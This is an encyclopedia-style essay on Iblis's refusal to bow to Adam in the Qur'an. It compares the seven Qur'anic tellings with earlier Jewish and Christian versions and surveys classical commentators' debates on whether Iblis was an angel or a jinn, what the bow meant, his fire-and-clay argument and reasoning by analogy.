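# Iblis's refusal to bow to Adam in the Qur'an and the Sufi tradition

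## The refusal as the Qur'an tells it

In the Qur'an, God creates Adam, the first human, and orders the angels to bow to the ground before him. All of them do except Iblis. In the fuller versions of the story, he says he is better than Adam because God made him from fire and Adam from clay. God expels him but grants him a respite until the Day of Judgment, and Iblis vows to use that time to lead humans astray. Islamic tradition identifies him with Satan (al-Shaytan), the tempter of humans. Most Muslim readers have taken the refusal as the first act of pride, but some Sufis have taken it as the act of a monotheist who would bow to no one but God.

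The Qur'an is the scripture of Islam, which Muslims believe God revealed to Muhammad, first in Mecca and then in Medina, between about 610 and 632. It has 114 chapters, or surahs, and a reference such as 2:34 means verse 34 of the second surah. One verse places Iblis among the jinn, beings whom God made from fire and who, like humans, can obey or disobey Him. Prostration (sajda) means bowing to the ground, which Muslims also do before God in their daily prayers. The overlap matters because of tawhid, the affirmation that God is one and that no creature may worship anything but God. Sufism is the mystical tradition of Islam, whose followers seek direct knowledge and love of God.

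Two questions recur in the long argument over the story. The first is whether a created being may rank itself above another that its maker tells it to honour. The second is what it should do when its maker's order seems to contradict a principle the maker gave it earlier. The Qur'an has a good deal of material on the first question, but less on the second than a reader who comes to it from the Sufis would expect.

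### Seven tellings

The story occurs in seven surahs, at lengths from a single verse to nearly twenty. Monferrer-Sala (2012), in *One More Time on the Arabized Nominal Form Iblīs*, lists eleven occurrences of the name Iblis in the Qur'an, nine of them in these passages. The other two (26:95 and 34:20) concern his later role as a tempter. The surahs are not arranged in chronological order. Bodman's reference article *Iblīs* treats the versions in surahs 15 and 38 as older than the one in surah 2, which comes from the Medinan years. But commentators gave the version in surah 2 most of their attention because it stands near the front of the book, even though Iblis does not speak in it.

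All seven passages contain the refusal. They differ in the exchange that follows it.

| Passage | God's question to Iblis | Iblis's answer | Whom he blames | What he requests | Limits God sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30-36 | None | None | No one | Nothing | None |
| 7:11-18 | What kept you from bowing when I commanded you? | I am better: You made me from fire and him from clay | God, for leading him astray (7:16) | Respite until the dead rise | No one is exempt; hell awaits him and all who follow him |
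| 15:26-44 | Why are you not among those who bow? | I will not bow to a mortal whom You made from black mud | God, for leading him astray (15:39) | Respite until the dead rise | An appointed end to the respite; no authority over God's servants, except those who follow him |
| 17:61-65 | None | Shall I bow to someone You made from clay? | God, in effect, for honouring Adam above him | Respite until the resurrection | No authority over God's servants |
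| 18:50 | None | None | No one | Nothing | None; God warns people against befriending him |
| 20:116-117 | None | None | No one | Nothing | None; God warns Adam that he is an enemy |
| 38:71-85 | What kept you from bowing to one I made with My hands? Are you proud, or one of the high ones? | I am better: You made me from fire and him from clay | No one | Respite until the dead rise | An appointed end to the respite; hell awaits him and his followers (Iblis himself exempts God's sincere servants) |

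In 2:34 only the narrator, God, describes Iblis's motive, saying that he refused and was proud. Translators render the end of the verse in two ways. In an English *Koran* on the University of Virginia's website he "was one of the unbelievers", while Bodman has him become one. The first rendering implies that the order to bow exposed an unbelief Iblis already had, and the second that he became an unbeliever by refusing. In either case, the charge of pride is in the Qur'an itself rather than a later guess by hostile commentators. It appears again in 7:13 and 38:74, and anyone who wants to defend Iblis has to address all three verses.

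Surah 7 has the first real conversation between God and Iblis. God asks what prevented Iblis from bowing "when I commanded thee", in Yusuf Ali's translation, *The Holy Quran* (1934). God treats the command as sufficient and mentions no merit in Adam. Iblis answers that he is better than Adam because God made him from fire and Adam from clay. He says nothing about the command, neither that he misheard it nor that it was wrong. God tells him that this is no place for arrogance and sends him down among the lowest of creatures. God does not discuss fire and clay, though commentators later did so at length.

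Iblis then asks for respite until the day the dead rise, and God grants it at once. Iblis then accuses God, though translators differ on how serious the accusation is. Yusuf Ali has "thrown me out of the Way", which could almost pass for a complaint about the expulsion. The Sahih International translation, in the online text *Surat Al-'A\`rāf (The Heights)*, has "put me in error", which makes God responsible for the refusal itself. The Virginia *Koran* has God leaving him "disappointed", the mildest of the three. The Arabic verb, *aghwa*, ordinarily means to lead someone astray, so the Sahih International rendering seems the closest. It is also the one that gives later theologians the most trouble. God does not reply to the charge. Iblis says that because of what God did to him, he will lie in wait for human beings on God's straight path and come at them from in front, behind, right and left,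 and that God will find most of them ungrateful. As Bodman points out, the vocabulary recalls the opening surah, the prayer in which Muslims ask God to guide them on the straight path.

The version in surah 38 begins before Adam exists. God tells the angels that He is about to make a human being from clay, and that they are to fall down before him once He has shaped him and breathed His spirit into him, so the order could not have come as a surprise. After the refusal God again asks what prevented Iblis, but now describes Adam as one He created with His own hands, and asks whether Iblis is haughty or one of the exalted. Iblis gives the same reply about fire and clay, word for word, as in 7:12. It does not answer God's point about His command in surah 7 or about His hands in surah 38.

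The endings also differ. In surah 38 Iblis blames nobody. He swears "by Thy Power" (Yusuf Ali's wording; others prefer "might") that he will mislead all of humanity except God's sincere servants. In 7:16 he uses the same verb to accuse God of misleading him, so across the two surahs he vows to do to human beings what he says God did to him. It is odd for an enemy to swear by the might of the one he has just disobeyed. Bodman takes the phrase as an admission that whatever power Iblis has comes from God, and the Sufi preacher Ahmad al-Ghazali (d. about 1126) would read it as the words of a lover.

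The remaining versions add smaller details. In 15:33 Iblis does not mention fire and says only that he is not one to bow to a mortal made of black mud. In 17:62 he names his grievance more openly than anywhere else, asking God whether this is the one, in the Virginia *Koran*'s wording, "whom Thou hast honored above me." The quarrel here is plainly about rank and God's right to assign it. God answers by telling him to go and stir people up with his voice, bring horsemen and foot soldiers against them, share in their wealth and children, and make them promises. Verse 18:50 says that Iblis was one of the jinn and so transgressed his Lord's command, which set off a long dispute over whether he had ever been an angel. The passage in surah 20 gives almost no detail, but it links Iblis's refusal to the temptation of Adam. God points Iblis out to Adam as an enemy who must not drive him from the garden,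 and three verses later Satan whispers to Adam about the tree. Surah 20 comes about as near as possible to saying that Iblis became Satan, which Bodman notes the Qur'an never states outright.

It is not entirely clear what Iblis is asking for when he asks for respite. Bodman observes that he gets no relief from his banishment, and that God has threatened no other punishment at that point. Iblis does get time and a task. Bodman concludes that he tempts people on God's instructions, much as Satan in the Book of Job tests a man with God's permission, and is therefore not God's adversary. This reading fits surah 17, where God practically tells Iblis how to tempt people, better than surah 7, where God hears his plan and then throws him out in disgrace. Bodman also finds it puzzling that God places His servants out of Iblis's reach, because many Muslim stories have Iblis tempting saints and even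 Muhammad. This is less puzzling if "authority" in 15:42 and 17:65 means power to compel, since Iblis could then tempt anyone but could not force God's servants to give in.

Iblis justifies his refusal by citing the stuff Adam is made of and his own higher rank. He does not say in any of the seven tellings that bowing to Adam would be worship of a creature, nor does he cite an earlier command to worship God alone or claim any special loyalty or love. He does accuse God of leading him astray (7:16 and 15:39), but both times he does so after he has been sentenced, to introduce his revenge and not to defend his refusal. The Sufis who took his side knew these verses by heart, and they had to supply a motive he does not state or find one underneath the motive he does. Three of the tellings, in surahs 2, 18 and 20, leave some room for this because they give him no speech, though God calls him proud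 in surah 2 and a transgressor in surah 18.

### The angels' question

The angels raise a difficulty before Iblis does. In 2:30 God tells them that He will place a *khalifa* on earth. Most English translators take the word to mean a deputy, someone with authority on God's behalf, but according to Bodman, Muslim interpreters have more often taken it to mean a successor to the beings who lived on earth before. The angels ask, almost in protest, whether God will really put a creature on earth who will do mischief and shed blood, while they praise Him and glorify His holiness. God replies, in Yusuf Ali's translation, "I know what ye know not."

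God then teaches Adam "the names, all of them", presents the bearers of the names to the angels, and asks the angels to name them. They cannot, and say that they know only what God has taught them. Adam then names them, and God reminds the angels that He knows what they disclose and what they have been hiding. In the next verse God orders the angels to bow to Adam, and they obey.

Readers disagree about which names Adam has learned here, and the answer affects what the bow means. Pickthall (1930), in *The Meaning of The Glorious Koran*, notes that some readers, Sufis especially, take the names to be the attributes of God, while others take them to be the names of animals and plants. Modern Western scholars have mostly thought of animals, because Adam names the beasts and birds in Genesis 2. Genesis Rabbah, a collection of Jewish commentary on Genesis, has an even closer parallel. The angels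 ask what this man will be like, and God tells them that his wisdom will exceed theirs. God parades the animals before the angels, who cannot name them, and then before Adam, who names the ox, camel, ass and horse.

Hussain (2024) argues in *Adam and the names* that this parallel has misled people. In the Jewish version Adam works the names out for himself and so proves his wisdom. In the Qur'an God tells him the answers beforehand, which proves little about Adam, and a list of animals would not answer the angels' worry about bloodshed. That worry was sound, since in 2:84 God addresses the Israelites about shedding one another's blood, using the same verb as the angels. Hussain also points out that the pronouns for the bearers of the names are masculine plurals, which Arabic keeps for rational beings. The apparent exceptions in the Qur'an either mix humans with animals or treat the sun and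 moon as persons. He therefore revives a suggestion from the early commentators that God introduced Adam to all his descendants, including those the angels had not considered when they foresaw the killers.

The grammatical point is strong against the view that Adam learned only the names of animals. It is weaker against some other views that Hussain reports from the commentators, that Adam learned the names of the angels or of every kind of thing, including humans, because either would fit the pronouns. The view that he learned the names of his descendants has the advantage that it alone connects God's demonstration to what the angels had asked.

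On the usual reading, which Bodman follows, the scene in surah 2 establishes that Adam is superior to the angels at least in knowledge, so they have a reason to bow and the order follows naturally. But God has only asserted that He knows best, and the angels obey with their question unanswered. On Hussain's reading, God does answer them before they obey, by showing them evidence of humanity's worth that they had missed, though this evidence has little bearing on who outranks whom. The text does not settle which reading is right, and the difference matters considerably for what a creature may expect when its maker's plans look wrong.

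On both readings, the angels still differ from Iblis. They object on a principle they could well have learned from God, that corruption and killing are bad. They also mention their own praise of God, which is a somewhat immodest comparison. God does not punish them for this, whereas in the Jewish tradition that Bodman cites as a parallel, some of the angels who object to Adam's creation die for it. In the Qur'an, God answers them, and they admit what they do not know and bow when the order comes. Iblis also phrases one of his refusals as a question ("Shall I bow...?" in 17:61), but he immediately threatens Adam's offspring without waiting for an answer.

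The comparison is limited because the angels question an announcement. When they speak in 2:30, God has not yet, in this version, told them to do anything, and once He does, they raise no further objection. The Qur'an shows that a creature may question its maker's plans before an order but may not refuse afterwards. The Sufi defence of Iblis needs a case in between, in which someone troubled by the order to bow asks God to explain it, and none of the seven tellings contains one.

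### Adam's confession

Adam also disobeys, and in surah 7 his disobedience comes directly after Iblis's. God lets Adam and his wife live in the garden but forbids them one tree. Satan tells them that God forbade it only to keep them from becoming angels or living for ever, and swears that he is their sincere adviser. They eat from the tree, and God asks whether He had not forbidden it to them and warned them about Satan.

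God questions Adam and his wife about breaking His order, as He had questioned Iblis ten verses earlier. They answer in 7:23 that they have wronged their own souls and will be lost unless God forgives them and has mercy. They do not mention that Satan had lied to them under oath, though this would have been a fairly good excuse. Iblis, whom no tempter had deceived, says that God led him astray. God grants Iblis the time he asks for and grants Adam and his wife the forgiveness they ask for, though He still sends the couple down to earth.

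In another account, Adam receives "words" from his Lord, who then turns to him in mercy (2:37). Bodman reports that some interpreters take these words to be a prayer of repentance like the one in 7:23, others the basic beliefs and practices of Islam, and still others a confession of faith. On the first view, God gives Adam the words of his apology, which raises the question of why Iblis was not given any. Surah 20 suggests a possible reason when God says that Adam forgot the command and lacked resolve (20:115). Forgetting a command under pressure from a liar is a different failing from refusing God directly. It is therefore hard to know how much of the difference between the two outcomes is due to Adam's repentance and how much to the kind of disobedience it was. Iblis could at least have imitated Adam's confession, but he does not try to in any of the accounts.

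### The older Jewish and Christian versions

The scene in which an angel refuses to bow comes from Jewish and Christian books outside the Bible, not from Genesis. Two of these books matter most.

The *Life of Adam and Eve* is an apocryphal account of the couple's life after they left the garden. In chapters 12-16, Satan tells Adam about his own fall to explain why he hates him. After God makes Adam in His image, the archangel Michael presents Adam to the angels and calls on them to worship the image of God, as God has commanded. Satan refuses to worship a being lower and younger than himself, and says that Adam ought to worship him. Michael warns him that God will be angry, and Satan replies that in that case he will set his throne above the stars. Satan argues from seniority and does not mention fire. Bodman attributes this argument to Iblis too, alongside the one from fire, but it appears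 in none of Iblis's speeches in the Qur'an.

The scene is different in the *Cave of Treasures*, a Syriac Christian retelling of biblical history. In the passage that Monferrer-Sala translates, God speaks to Adam rather than to the angels. He declares Adam king, priest, prophet and master over everything He has made, and the angels kneel when they hear this. God gives no separate order that Satan could disobey. Satan envies the honour given to Adam and says that he is fire and spirit and will not worship a thing made of dust. God strips him of his robe of glory and casts him out. Satan's words are the closest parallel to what Iblis says in 7:12 and 38:76.

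Both books give a reason for the bow. In the *Life*, Michael summons the angels to bow to the one creature who bears God's likeness. Honouring a king's image honours the king, so an angel devoted to God would have every motive to kneel. In the *Cave*, the reason is Christian, since Adam foreshadows Christ and the angels can praise him as such.

In the Qur'an God never calls Adam His image. Hussain, who here follows the historian Nicolai Sinai, explains the omission as a precaution, since the phrase might have made Adam half divine, whereas a *khalifa* remains a subordinate. He reports a related observation by Holger Zellentin. In the *Cave* the angels direct their praise at Adam. In 2:30 they use the same vocabulary of praise and glorification, but they address it to God. The angels of the Qur'an still go down on the ground before Adam, and they keep their worship for his maker. (The idea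 that God made Adam in His image does occur in a hadith, a report of Muhammad's sayings, and Bodman notes that it proved controversial.)

The change removes much of the danger to tawhid, but also the explanation for why the angels should bow to a creature. The Qur'an offers possible reasons: God breathed His spirit into Adam (38:72), created him with His hands (38:75) and taught him the names (2:31). But God never explicitly gives any of these as the reason for the order. The mention of His hands comes closest, but He makes it only afterwards, when He questions Iblis. Readers have to infer a reason or accept God's command as sufficient, as 7:12 implies.

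How these stories reached Arabia is uncertain. Anderson and Stone, in *An Electronic Edition of the Life of Adam and Eve*, call the *Life* very difficult to date. Monferrer-Sala puts the *Cave* in the fifth or sixth century, which would make it at most about two hundred years older than the Qur'an. He thinks the legend could have come through Jews or Christians, in several languages, and perhaps from a mixture of oral versions. The name "Iblis" doesn't settle the question either. Most Western scholars derive it from the Greek *diabolos*, devil, but disagree over whether it passed through Syriac. Muslim commentators have usually preferred an Arabic root that means to despair. Monferrer-Sala accepts that the Greek derivation is linguistically convincing but proposes another, from the Hebrew *Elohim* in the phrase "sons of God", by way of two mistakes in copying Arabic letters. His proposal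 is ingenious, but two mistakes are a lot to assume when the simpler derivation works.

Borrowing went in both directions, and Christians who later wrote in Arabic used the name Iblis for their own fallen angel. In the *Kitab al-Majall*, an Arabic reworking of the *Cave* that survives in a manuscript from about the ninth century, Iblis claims to be God and falls from heaven in the second hour of the sixth day. God creates Adam in the third hour, so Iblis falls before there is an Adam to bow to. Yet a few pages later, the same book describes the devil as envying the gifts that God has given Adam.

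Hussain adds a general caution that a resemblance does not establish a source, because a Qur'anic story may have arisen independently of its parallels or may be older than the rabbinic text that looks like its model. The case for shared material is still good for the refusal itself. Bodman finds Satan's pride, the comparison of fire with dirt, the order of creation and the command to worship Adam in the older books taken together, and that is too much overlap to put down to chance. He also finds that Satan is an angel in every one of these books, so the Iblis of 18:50, who belongs to the jinn, has no counterpart in them.

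## Early commentators on the order, the bow and the argument from fire

In every telling God orders the angels to bow, yet in 18:50 Iblis is one of the jinn. It would seem that a jinn could ignore an order to angels without disobeying God. Muslim scholars saw this difficulty early, and soon they were arguing about angels as much as about Iblis. If he was an angel, then angels can sin. Bodman notes that this bears on the reliability of revelation, since Muslims believe that the angel Gabriel brought the Qur'an to Muhammad.

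### Angel or jinn

Al-Tabari (839–923), a scholar who worked in Baghdad for about fifty years, collected the early opinions in *The History of al-Tabari*. He quoted each report with the names of the people who had passed it on, even when the next report contradicted it. Many of his reports about Iblis are attributed to Ibn Abbas (d. about 687), a cousin of Muhammad, but they can hardly all be his because they disagree about what happened.

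In most of the early commentators' accounts, Iblis is an angel. He belongs to the noblest of the angelic tribes, keeps watch over Paradise and governs the lowest heaven and the earth. Qur'an 18:50 calls him one of the jinn, which these commentators took as the name of his tribe and connected with *janna*, the Arabic word for the garden of Paradise. In one version his original name was al-Harith, and God made his tribe from scorching fire and the other angels from light. In another he was Azazil, who lived on earth and was among the most devout and learned of the angels, which made him haughty. Bodman connects this name with the Azazel of Leviticus 16, who reappears as a fallen archangel in the *Apocalypse of Abraham*.

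In a longer report, the jinn lived on earth first and began to kill each other, so God sent Iblis against them with an army of angels. He slaughtered many of them, drove the rest to islands and mountainsides, and told himself that nobody had ever done such a thing before. God knew of his pride, but the angels with him did not. The story also explains why the angels in surah 2 expect Adam to shed blood, since they had watched the jinn do so. God replies that He knows what they do not, and al-Tabari reports a view that this refers to Iblis's hidden pride rather than to Adam's merits.

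Other reports make Iblis a jinn by birth. Shahr ibn Hawshab, who died early in the eighth century, said that Iblis was one of the jinn whom the angels drove away, and that an angel captured him and took him up to heaven. Sa'd ibn Mas'ud added that Iblis was young when he was captured and that he worshipped alongside the angels. In an anonymous story, he serves as a judge for a thousand years, so conscientiously that God calls him "arbiter". He grows proud of the title, and two thousand years of war follow. God sends a fire to consume the fighters, and Iblis escapes to heaven, where he worships harder than anyone else.

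The story of the captive leaves the angels blameless and explains why a jinn was among them when God gave the order. The angelic versions imply that at least one angel disobeyed. In a further report, God creates some beings, orders them to bow to Adam, and burns them when they refuse. A second group also refuses and is burned, and only a third agrees. The report ends by placing Iblis among those who refused. If these beings were angels, the report implies that many angels disobeyed and that Iblis was not the first to refuse, but Teuma, in *The Nature of "Iblis" in the Qur'an as Interpreted by the Commentators*, finds it unclear whether they were.

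In several of these stories, Iblis was already proud before the order, which only exposed his pride. Al-Tabari adds in his own introduction that Iblis claimed to be divine and reportedly called on those under his control to worship him. Two early authorities, Qatada and Ibn Jurayj, applied to him the verse that threatens hell for anyone who claims to be a god besides God (21:29). The Sufis who later portrayed Iblis as the strictest of monotheists therefore went against this tradition as well as the Qur'an's charge of pride.

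In his *History*, al-Tabari does not choose between the reports. He says the most likely view is one that agrees with 18:50, but this rules out little because each side read that verse in its own way. He allows that Iblis may have disobeyed because he was a jinn, because he was proud of his worship, learning and office, or for some other reason. Al-Tabari thought that only a report with valid proof could settle the matter, and he had no such report.

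Later commentators used grammar and their beliefs about angels to argue over whether Iblis was one. In Arabic, an exception can belong to the group named, as in "all the guests left except Zayd", or fall outside it, as in "all the guests left except the dog". "The angels bowed, except Iblis" therefore does not settle whether he was an angel. The verb in 18:50 is also ambiguous, since *kana min al-jinn* can mean that Iblis was one of the jinn or that he became one. In the same way, 2:34 can mean that he was or became one of the unbelievers.

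Those who thought Iblis was a jinn had better arguments from elsewhere in the Qur'an. Verse 18:50 mentions his offspring, and angels have none. God made him from fire, but according to a hadith from Muhammad's wife A'isha, He made the angels from light. In 34:40-41 God asks the angels whether people used to worship them, and they answer that those people worshipped the jinn, which suggests that angels and jinn are different beings. Many theologians also held that angels cannot sin, because God trusts them with His messages. Al-Zamakhshari, a commentator of the rationalist Mu'tazili school, added that the "so" in "he was one of the jinn, and so transgressed" is causal, meaning that Iblis disobeyed because he was a jinn.

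Teuma collects the replies of commentators who held that Iblis was an angel. Al-Tabari argued in his commentary that God may make angels from more than one material, and may allow one of them to have children and to sin. Al-Baydawi thought that most angels, but not all, are incapable of sin, and that light and fire are the same in essence. Al-Alusi suggested that God may have stripped Iblis of his angelic qualities before he disobeyed, so that he was no longer an angel when he sinned. This keeps angels sinless, but it means that God took away what kept Iblis obedient just before testing his obedience.

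| Commentator | What Iblis was |
|---|---|
| al-Tabari (d. 923) | An angel, with some hesitation over 18:50 |
| al-Zamakhshari (d. 1144) | A jinn, because angels cannot sin |
| Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (d. 1210) | A jinn, because he has offspring |
| al-Baydawi (d. about 1300) | An angel by nature who behaved like a jinn |
| al-Alusi (d. 1854) | A jinn in his comments on 18:50, apparently an angel in those on 2:34 |
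| Muhammad Abduh and Rashid Rida (about 1900) | An angel, because the jinn are a class of angels |

Harut and Marut, two angels whom 2:102 connects with the teaching of magic, posed another difficulty for the claim that angels cannot sin. Bodman retells a story about them from the fifteenth-century scholar al-Suyuti. The angels want to prove that they could easily resist the temptations that defeat human beings, so God sends these two to earth to prove it. They desire a woman, who eventually lets them choose between worshipping an idol, killing someone and drinking wine. They choose the wine, and once drunk they commit fornication and murder. Al-Alusi mentions a more careful position, that only the angels who carry God's messages and those nearest to Him are certainly incapable of sin. If that is right, Iblis's sin casts no doubt on the transmission of the Qur'an, even if he was an angel.

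The dispute over whether Iblis was an angel does little to excuse him, because in 7:12 God asks what kept him from bowing when He had commanded him. Those who thought he was an angel cited this verse as evidence, since God had commanded only the angels and had evidently commanded Iblis. *سُوْرَةُ الْاَعْرَافِ*, a modern commentary on surah 7, infers from the same verse that God had addressed Iblis specifically, in addition to the angels. Iblis never says that the order was meant for others, though that would have been his simplest defence.

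### What the bow meant

Because 41:37 forbids people to bow to the sun or the moon, commentators had to explain how God could order the angels to bow to Adam.

Many commentators explained the angels' bow to Adam as a greeting or a mark of respect, like the bow to Joseph in surah 12. As a boy, Joseph dreams that eleven stars, the sun and the moon bow to him (12:4). Years later, when he holds high office in Egypt, his parents and brothers fall down before him, and he tells his father that this fulfils the dream (12:100). His father Jacob is a prophet, and nothing in the surah suggests that any of them has done wrong. Commentators inferred that people once greeted the great in this way, and that God later replaced the custom for Muslims with the greeting "peace". One of al-Tabari's reports does not fit this sequence neatly, because the greeting already appears in Adam's time. After the angels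 bow to Adam, God sends him to say "Peace be upon you" to them and tells him that this will be the greeting for him and his descendants.

Others held that Adam was only a direction of prayer, as the Kaaba in Mecca is for Muslims, who bow towards it but worship God. This reading avoids implying that the angels worshipped Adam, but it fits the story less well. In 17:62 Iblis resents the honour God has done to Adam, and it is hard to see why he would be so jealous of a direction of prayer. Defenders of this reading can answer that God honours whatever He chooses as a direction, as He honoured the Kaaba. A few commentators took *sajda* here in a looser sense, as a show of humility without putting the forehead on the ground.

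Some reports emphasize Adam's merit and others God's order. *Discussion of the Narrations*, from the Shi'i tradition, cites a report from Muhammad's grandson al-Husayn that the angels bowed to acknowledge Adam's virtue and God's mercy towards him, not to worship him in God's place. Al-Tabari cites a report from the eighth-century historian Ibn Ishaq that the angels fell down to keep an agreement they had made with God and to show their obedience to Him.

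On any of these readings, Iblis could have obeyed without compromising tawhid. Bowing to someone is worship only if the person bowing takes him for a god or offers him what belongs to God. Jacob's bow is good evidence for this, since he was a prophet and would have committed idolatry if bowing to a creature were worship in itself. Muslims hold that every prophet taught tawhid, and that God may change the rules about greetings from one community to another but never tawhid.

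A creature that refused to bow to Adam for the sake of tawhid would therefore have misunderstood God's order. The mistake would be understandable, since the order as the Qur'an reports it does not specify what kind of bow is meant. The angels could only infer this from who gave the order. God does not command idolatry, so the bow could not be idolatrous.

### The argument from fire

Iblis doesn't raise this worry. His remark about fire and clay needs several unspoken steps before it becomes an argument for staying on his feet:

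1. Fire is better than clay.
2. Whatever God makes from the better material is itself better.
3. God made Iblis from fire and Adam from clay, so Iblis is better than Adam.
4. The better need not bow to the worse.
5. So Iblis need not bow to Adam.

Al-Tabari's reports fill out the speech. In one, Iblis also says that he is older than Adam and physically stronger, as fire is stronger than clay. In another, God had sent Iblis to collect the soil for Adam's body, so he knew how humble the material was. In a third, he visits the body during the forty nights it lies unfinished. He kicks it to hear the sound it makes, crawls through it, and promises to ruin it if God gives him authority over it and to disobey it if God gives it authority over him. In that version he has made up his mind before God gives Adam life, and the argument about fire looks like a justification he found afterwards.

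Many commentators attacked the first step of Iblis's argument, that fire is better than clay. Fire is bright and rises, but it is also restless and destructive, whereas clay, though dark and heavy, stays where it is and lets plants grow. Muslims can pray on earth and purify themselves with earth or water, but never with fire. A passage that Bodman quotes from Seyyed Hossein Nasr's 2015 Qur'an commentary extends the comparison to character, with the humility of clay leading Adam to repent and the haughtiness of fire leading Iblis to his ruin.

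The reply that Adam ranks higher because clay is better than fire concedes too much. It still accepts the second step of Iblis's argument, that a creature should be judged by its material. Bodman's own, stronger objection is that God has not revealed which material is better, so ranking clay above fire is as speculative as the reverse.

Commentators objected to the second step of Iblis's argument, from better material to higher rank, by pointing out that God gave Adam His spirit and made him with His own hands, as well as from clay. The fourteenth-century commentator Ibn Kathir says that Iblis looked at what Adam came from and not at the honour God had done him. In one of al-Tabari's reports, God deliberately makes Adam with His own hands so that He can later ask Iblis how he can be too proud for something that God was not too proud to make. The Qur'an also ranks human beings, at least, by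 piety (49:13), and being made of fire does not show that Iblis was pious.

The story of Joseph is a counterexample to the fourth step, at least if the bow was a greeting. Jacob bowed to Joseph even though he was Joseph's father and a prophet before him, and so ranked higher by the usual standards.

Even if all these objections failed, Iblis would still be arguing against an order he had received. Muslim jurists call an analogy that contradicts an explicit text *fasid al-i'tibar*, meaning roughly that it is invalid before anyone has examined it. Here the explicit text is the command to bow, which came from God, who made both fire and clay and decides the rank of His creatures.

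### The first to use qiyas

The jurists had a professional interest in this, because most schools of Islamic law rely on reasoning by analogy, or qiyas. The usual example is wine, which the Qur'an forbids. When a jurist meets a drink that the texts do not mention, he looks for the reason behind the ban on wine, called the *illa*. If wine is forbidden because it intoxicates, and the other drink also intoxicates, he forbids it too.

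In *Hadith 195*, from the ninth-century collection of al-Darimi, the scholar Ibn Sirin says that Iblis was the first to use qiyas (reasoning by analogy), and that people worshipped the sun and moon only because of it. He presumably meant that they inferred the divinity of these bodies from their brightness. Bodman calls the saying a well-known hadith, but it doesn't go back to Muhammad. Al-Hasan al-Basri said much the same about Iblis, and both men lived in Basra and died in about 728. In a harsher version attributed to Ibn Abbas, God will put anyone who relies on his own logic in religion together with Iblis. Motala, in *The First Person to Apply Logic Was Iblis*, could find no complete chain of transmitters for this version. It seems fairly safe to place the saying in early eighth-century Basra, but less safe to trace it further back.

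The saying was a useful slogan for opponents of legal analogy (qiyas). In Shi'i tradition, the imam Ja'far al-Sadiq (d. 765) uses it against Abu Hanifa, the founder of the law school best known for qiyas. *Hadith 195* lists a book by Ibn Hazm among the works that cite it. Ibn Hazm, an eleventh-century jurist from Muslim Spain, wanted to derive the law from the wording of the texts alone. The saying later spread beyond the law schools, and the poet Rumi put it into verse.

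Defenders of qiyas generally accepted the saying but narrowed it. Al-Shafi'i (d. 820), whose account of qiyas became a model for later jurists, allowed qiyas only where no text already gives a ruling, and Iblis had a ruling directly from God. The commentary *سُوْرَةُ الْاَعْرَافِ* includes this limit in its version of the saying, in which Iblis was the first to draw an analogy despite a clear command. *Irsyad Usul al-Fiqh #19*, an answer from a Malaysian mufti's office, likewise counts qiyas among the sources of law and applies the warning to people who depend on logic alone. Bodman adds, in the defenders' favour, that a proper qiyas starts from a ruling God has already given. God had given none about the merits of fire and clay, so Iblis had no settled case to argue from.

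The narrower version fits Iblis better than it fits the sun worshippers in Ibn Sirin's saying, who are not defying any command they had received. Ibn Sirin may well have distrusted analogy more broadly than suited later jurists. But the later opponents of qiyas (reasoning by analogy) have their own difficulty, because rejecting every analogy on account of one bad one is itself an argument by analogy.

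Whichever side is right, the complaint about qiyas applies only to a creature that sets its own reasoning against an order. Some Sufis thought Iblis had instead refused because the order conflicted with an earlier one.

### Adam and the rank of the angels

Some theologians ranked the angels above Adam, though the angels themselves had not claimed to be better than him. *Houston, al-Rāzī Has a Problem* (Malik, 2025) examines Fakhr al-Din al-Razi's case for the angels, mostly through a thirteenth-century abridgement. Al-Razi belonged to the Ash'aris, one of the main schools of Sunni theology. Most Ash'aris, like the Shi'is, ranked prophets and righteous people above the angels. The Mu'tazilis and the philosophers ranked the angels higher, and several later scholars, including al-Taftazani (d. 1390), declined to decide. Al-Razi argued for humans in one book, leaned towards the angels in another,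 and firmly favoured the angels in *The Sublime Objectives*, which many regard as his last theological work.

The bow was a large part of the case that humans rank above angels. Supporters argued that God would not have made the angels bow to someone beneath them, and that even Iblis complained that God had honoured Adam above him. They added that God made Adam His *khalifa*, chose him "over all the worlds" (3:33) and taught him names the angels did not know.

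Al-Razi replied that the order had not gone to all the angels. Verse 7:206 says of those near God that "to Him they prostrate", and the Arabic puts "to Him" before the verb, which implies that they bow to nobody else. He concluded that the angels of heaven cannot have bowed to Adam, and that the order must have been for the angels who work on earth. He limited the other evidence to the earth as well. Adam was *khalifa* only there, "all the worlds" means the earth's inhabitants, and the angels who did not know the names were the earthly ones. There is some precedent for this in one of al-Tabari's reports, where God gives the order only to the angels who were with Iblis and not to those in the heavens. But 15:30 says that the angels bowed "all of them together", which would be a strange description if only some of them had bowed.

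Al-Razi's use of 7:206 is close to the later Sufi defence of Iblis, because it excuses the highest angels from bowing to Adam on the ground that they bow to God alone. But in al-Razi's argument God Himself makes the exception, in a verse that limits the scope of another, so no angel has to decide that the order does not apply to him. The argument also fits badly with the view that Adam was only a direction of prayer, because angels who faced Adam and bowed to God would still have been bowing to God alone and would not have needed to be excused.

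Those who ranked humans above angels also argued that human worship deserves more credit because it is harder, since angels have no desires to distract them. Al-Razi answered that a baker works much harder for his bread than a king does, yet nobody thinks the baker outranks the king. He added that a sickly man who struggles to stay well is no better than a healthy one. The comparison with health is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that the healthy man is better off. The other side was arguing about who deserves more credit, and a person can be worse off and deserve more.

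Al-Razi also gave eleven arguments from scripture for the angels' superiority, which vary a good deal in quality. Angels worship God night and day without slackening (21:19-20). They ask Him to forgive human beings but never ask forgiveness for themselves, whereas Adam, Noah and Abraham all did. In 17:70 God says that He preferred humans over "much" of what He created, rather than "all". Gabriel taught Muhammad (53:5), and al-Razi thought that a teacher outranks his pupil. His arguments are weaker when he cites 2:285, where the angels come before the prophets in a list of things to believe in, and 12:31, where some Egyptian women find Joseph so handsome that they call him an angel.

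Three further arguments are based on reason and draw heavily on the philosopher Avicenna. Angels have no bodies, know things without learning them, and never tire of serving God. Human beings start as a drop of fluid and end as a corpse, and al-Razi counts nineteen forces, including sight, digestion and anger, that hinder their minds.

Theologians on the other side replied that God was Muhammad's real teacher and Gabriel only delivered the lesson. They also replied that the list in 2:285 may follow the order of creation. Carrying messages is also poor evidence of rank, since kings send servants with letters to their ministers. The argument from "much" in 17:70 is harder to answer, though it shows only that something may outrank humanity, not what that something is.

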